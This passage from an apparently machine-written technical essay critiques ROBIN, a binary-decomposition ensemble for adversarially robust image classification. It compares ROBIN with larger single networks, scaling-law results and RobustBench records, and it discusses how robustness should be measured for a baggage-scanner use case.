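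Sharing layers saves less compute during training if each arm has its own perturbations, as in ROBIN. With ten arms, the shared layers have to process ten perturbed versions of each picture, which takes ten times the computation. Using one perturbation for all the arms would avoid this, but models trained that way were less robust in Philippon and Gagné's experiments.

### The comparisons that are missing

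Qian and colleagues did not compare ROBIN with a single network of the same total size, or with an average of ten adversarially trained ten-class networks, so ROBIN's gain could come from the binary tasks, the extra weights or combining several networks.

The ROBIN paper comes close to the second comparison with the five ten-class networks in its gradient study, but it reports only how well their gradients align. The robust accuracy of those five networks combined, if they were adversarially trained, would have shown how much of ROBIN's gain comes from using an ensemble of any kind.

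Qian and colleagues answer the objection about size by saying that a larger model is usually not more robust. They cite their own results, in which single ResNet-50s and ResNet-18s were within a point of each other. But the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-50 has only about twice as many weights as ResNet-18, while ROBIN has ten times as many. They also trained ResNet-50 for 150 epochs and ResNet-18 for 80. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *PRBench* that adversarially trained networks are prone to overfitting. The longer training could therefore have cancelled a benefit of size.

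Other results in the same paper suggest that the choice of network matters more than the decomposition. One ResNet-18 without decomposition is more robust than ten small convolutional arms, by about 6 points in l2 and 10 in l-infinity.

An equal-size test could also shrink the arms instead of enlarging the single network. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the channels per layer, so cutting ResNet-18's first stage from 64 channels to 20, and the later stages in proportion, gives an arm about a tenth of the size. Ten such arms would need about as much compute as one ResNet-18. If binary tasks are simpler, arms this small should be enough.

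### What one larger network gains

Later results give less support to the view that size hardly matters. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists results for several training methods applied to networks of different sizes. The larger networks below are WideResNets, which have more channels per layer than ordinary ResNets. Each takes roughly as much computation per picture as nine to twelve ResNet-18s, which is close to what ROBIN takes, but has less than half as many weights as ROBIN.

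| Training method | Norm | ResNet-18 or close variant | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger data augmentation | l-infinity | 52.5% | 57.8% |
| Training for large perturbations | l-infinity | 51.1% | 58.0% |
| Generated pictures | l-infinity | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Generated pictures and improved augmentation | l2 | 75.9% | 78.8% |

The gains are about 5 to 7 points in l-infinity and 3 in l2, compared with 1.1 and 1.9 for ROBIN with ResNet-18 arms. The benchmark also uses AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attacks used on ROBIN. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, one method reaches 25.3% robust accuracy with ResNet-18 and 35.0% with ResNet-50, although these two architectures seemed equally robust in the ROBIN experiments.

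A larger network doesn't always help this much. Going from the small to the large version of one vision transformer, a different type of network, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.1% to only 57.6%. Two very large WideResNets trained by another method differ by 0.3 points.

The scaling law that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their CIFAR-10 experiments suggests why. For a network with N weights and D training pictures, it predicts a loss of

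$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where the other letters are constants, some of which depend on the quality of the pictures. A larger network reduces only the first term. If the second term is already the larger one, as it may well be with CIFAR-10's 50,000 real pictures, doubling the network changes little.

In this model, extra compute helps most when N and D increase at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the network should have about three times as many weights and train on about three times as many pictures. ROBIN instead uses the extra compute to train ten networks on the same pictures.

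Bartoldson and colleagues tested this advice. They trained a network with 79 million weights on more generated pictures, using the same compute budget as the previous best model, which had 267 million weights. The smaller network reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one percentage point more than the larger one.

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains in two comparisons. Making a 28-layer WideResNet two and a half times as wide, which gives it about six times as many weights, raised robust accuracy from 58.3% to 61.6%. Training the wider network for six times as many epochs, with 20 million generated images instead of one million, raised it further to 64.4%.

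Some improvements need no extra compute. RobustBench lists a single network much like ResNet-18, from a paper on overfitting in adversarial training, that reaches 67.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 0.5. ROBIN's main result at that budget is 63.6% under 10-step PGD, a weaker attack. The ROBIN paper also reports a higher set of l2 results that would reverse the order, but its 75.0% for a single ResNet-18 is hard to reconcile with the benchmark. In l-infinity, two methods designed to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training reach 43.2% and 43.9% with single networks of this type, against 44.8% for ROBIN under PGD. The ROBIN experiments therefore seem to have started from a fairly weak baseline, which is easier to improve on.

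### The current records

The highest robust accuracies in the RobustBench tables as of May 2026 are:

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The 73.7% is the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' largest model, which was trained on 500 million images, nearly all of them generated. Bunzel gives 75.3% for another model, MeanSparse, but that is its accuracy under AutoAttack alone. The benchmark now lists MeanSparse at 73.1%, because Croce and colleagues use the lowest robust accuracy found by any accepted attack. This 2.2-point correction is as large as ROBIN's gain with ResNets.

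Stalder and colleagues added random noise to each picture and then smoothed it with a filter that preserves edges. Their model reached 74.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with about 35% of the record model's training compute, but 73.0% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise. They think gradient masking explains part of the method's advantage at larger budgets, so 73.7% remains the more reliable record.

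None of the listed models splits the task into binary ones. A few combine networks, but each network chooses among all the classes. One is a group of three ResNet-50s that scores 51.6% on CIFAR-10, and others mix an accurate network with a robust one. *PRBench* compares 13 training methods on 229 models, and none of the methods is a binary decomposition. There is no sign that anyone has tried the idea on strong models, so its absence from these comparisons doesn't show that it fails on them.

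The record model took more than 10²¹ operations to train, so a test with ten such arms would take more than 10²², about as much as Bartoldson and colleagues report for their whole study of hundreds of training runs. A gain of two points would still be notable at this level, where the previous record was 71.1%. But the gain would have to persist under better training, and ROBIN's lead nearly vanished with MART.

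Decomposition also cannot raise the ceiling on robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that it will level off near 90% on CIFAR-10, because some perturbations within the budget change what a picture shows. Three team members and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that the record model misclassified, and 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. The ceiling should be higher for coarser classes, since a horse altered to look like a deer is still an animal.

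### Why CIFAR-100 is not a test of class count

The records for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are 31 points apart, but this gap reflects different training methods as well as the 90 additional classes. The method and architecture behind the CIFAR-100 record reach 70.7% on CIFAR-10, so the gap is 28 points when both are held fixed.

CIFAR-100 is also harder without an attacker. Bunzel looked up the clean accuracy that the robust models' architectures reach with standard training, and the median was 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.8% on CIFAR-100. For the matched pair of robust models, dividing robust by clean accuracy gives 76% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on CIFAR-100, so a large gap remains after this adjustment.

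Some of that remaining gap could come from the number of classes, but CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training pictures per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and many of its classes look alike. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100 and a higher record robust accuracy, but its pictures are larger, its training set is much bigger and the usual perturbation budget is half as large. Comparing leaderboards can't separate the effects of these differences.

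### When a coarse answer is enough

Compute is not an argument against using a binary model if the user never needs the fine classes. In Qian and colleagues' airport scanner example, one binary network is enough, and it needs no more compute than one multiclass network. A network trained on fine labels, with its answers merged afterwards, takes the same compute to run, but someone has to label every knife, bottle and battery in the training set.

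The choice between them should therefore depend on measured robustness. For a scanner, overall robust accuracy is a poor measure, because an attacker wants to make a dangerous item look harmless and has little reason to do the reverse. It is better to set each model's alarm threshold so that it flags the same share of harmless bags, such as 1%, and then measure the share of dangerous items it still flags under attack. Otherwise, a model could look robust by raising more alarms.

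The attack has to target the "dangerous or not" decision directly, and it should resemble what an attacker can do. Someone packing a bag can rearrange or cover objects but can't edit the scanner's pixels, so robustness to small pixel changes may be weak evidence of robustness in baggage screening.

Fine labels are most likely to help when the training set is small and the labels are accurate. So anyone who already has fine labels should train one model on them and another on coarse labels, with the same network size and tuning, and compare the two.

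If the user needs all the classes, the sensible starting point is a single multiclass network with well-tuned adversarial training, as large as the compute available for running it allows. A set of binary classifiers is worth considering only if it beats both that network and an average of several multiclass networks using the same total compute. The comparison should cover clean accuracy, robust accuracy at several perturbation sizes under attacks designed for each model, and time per prediction.
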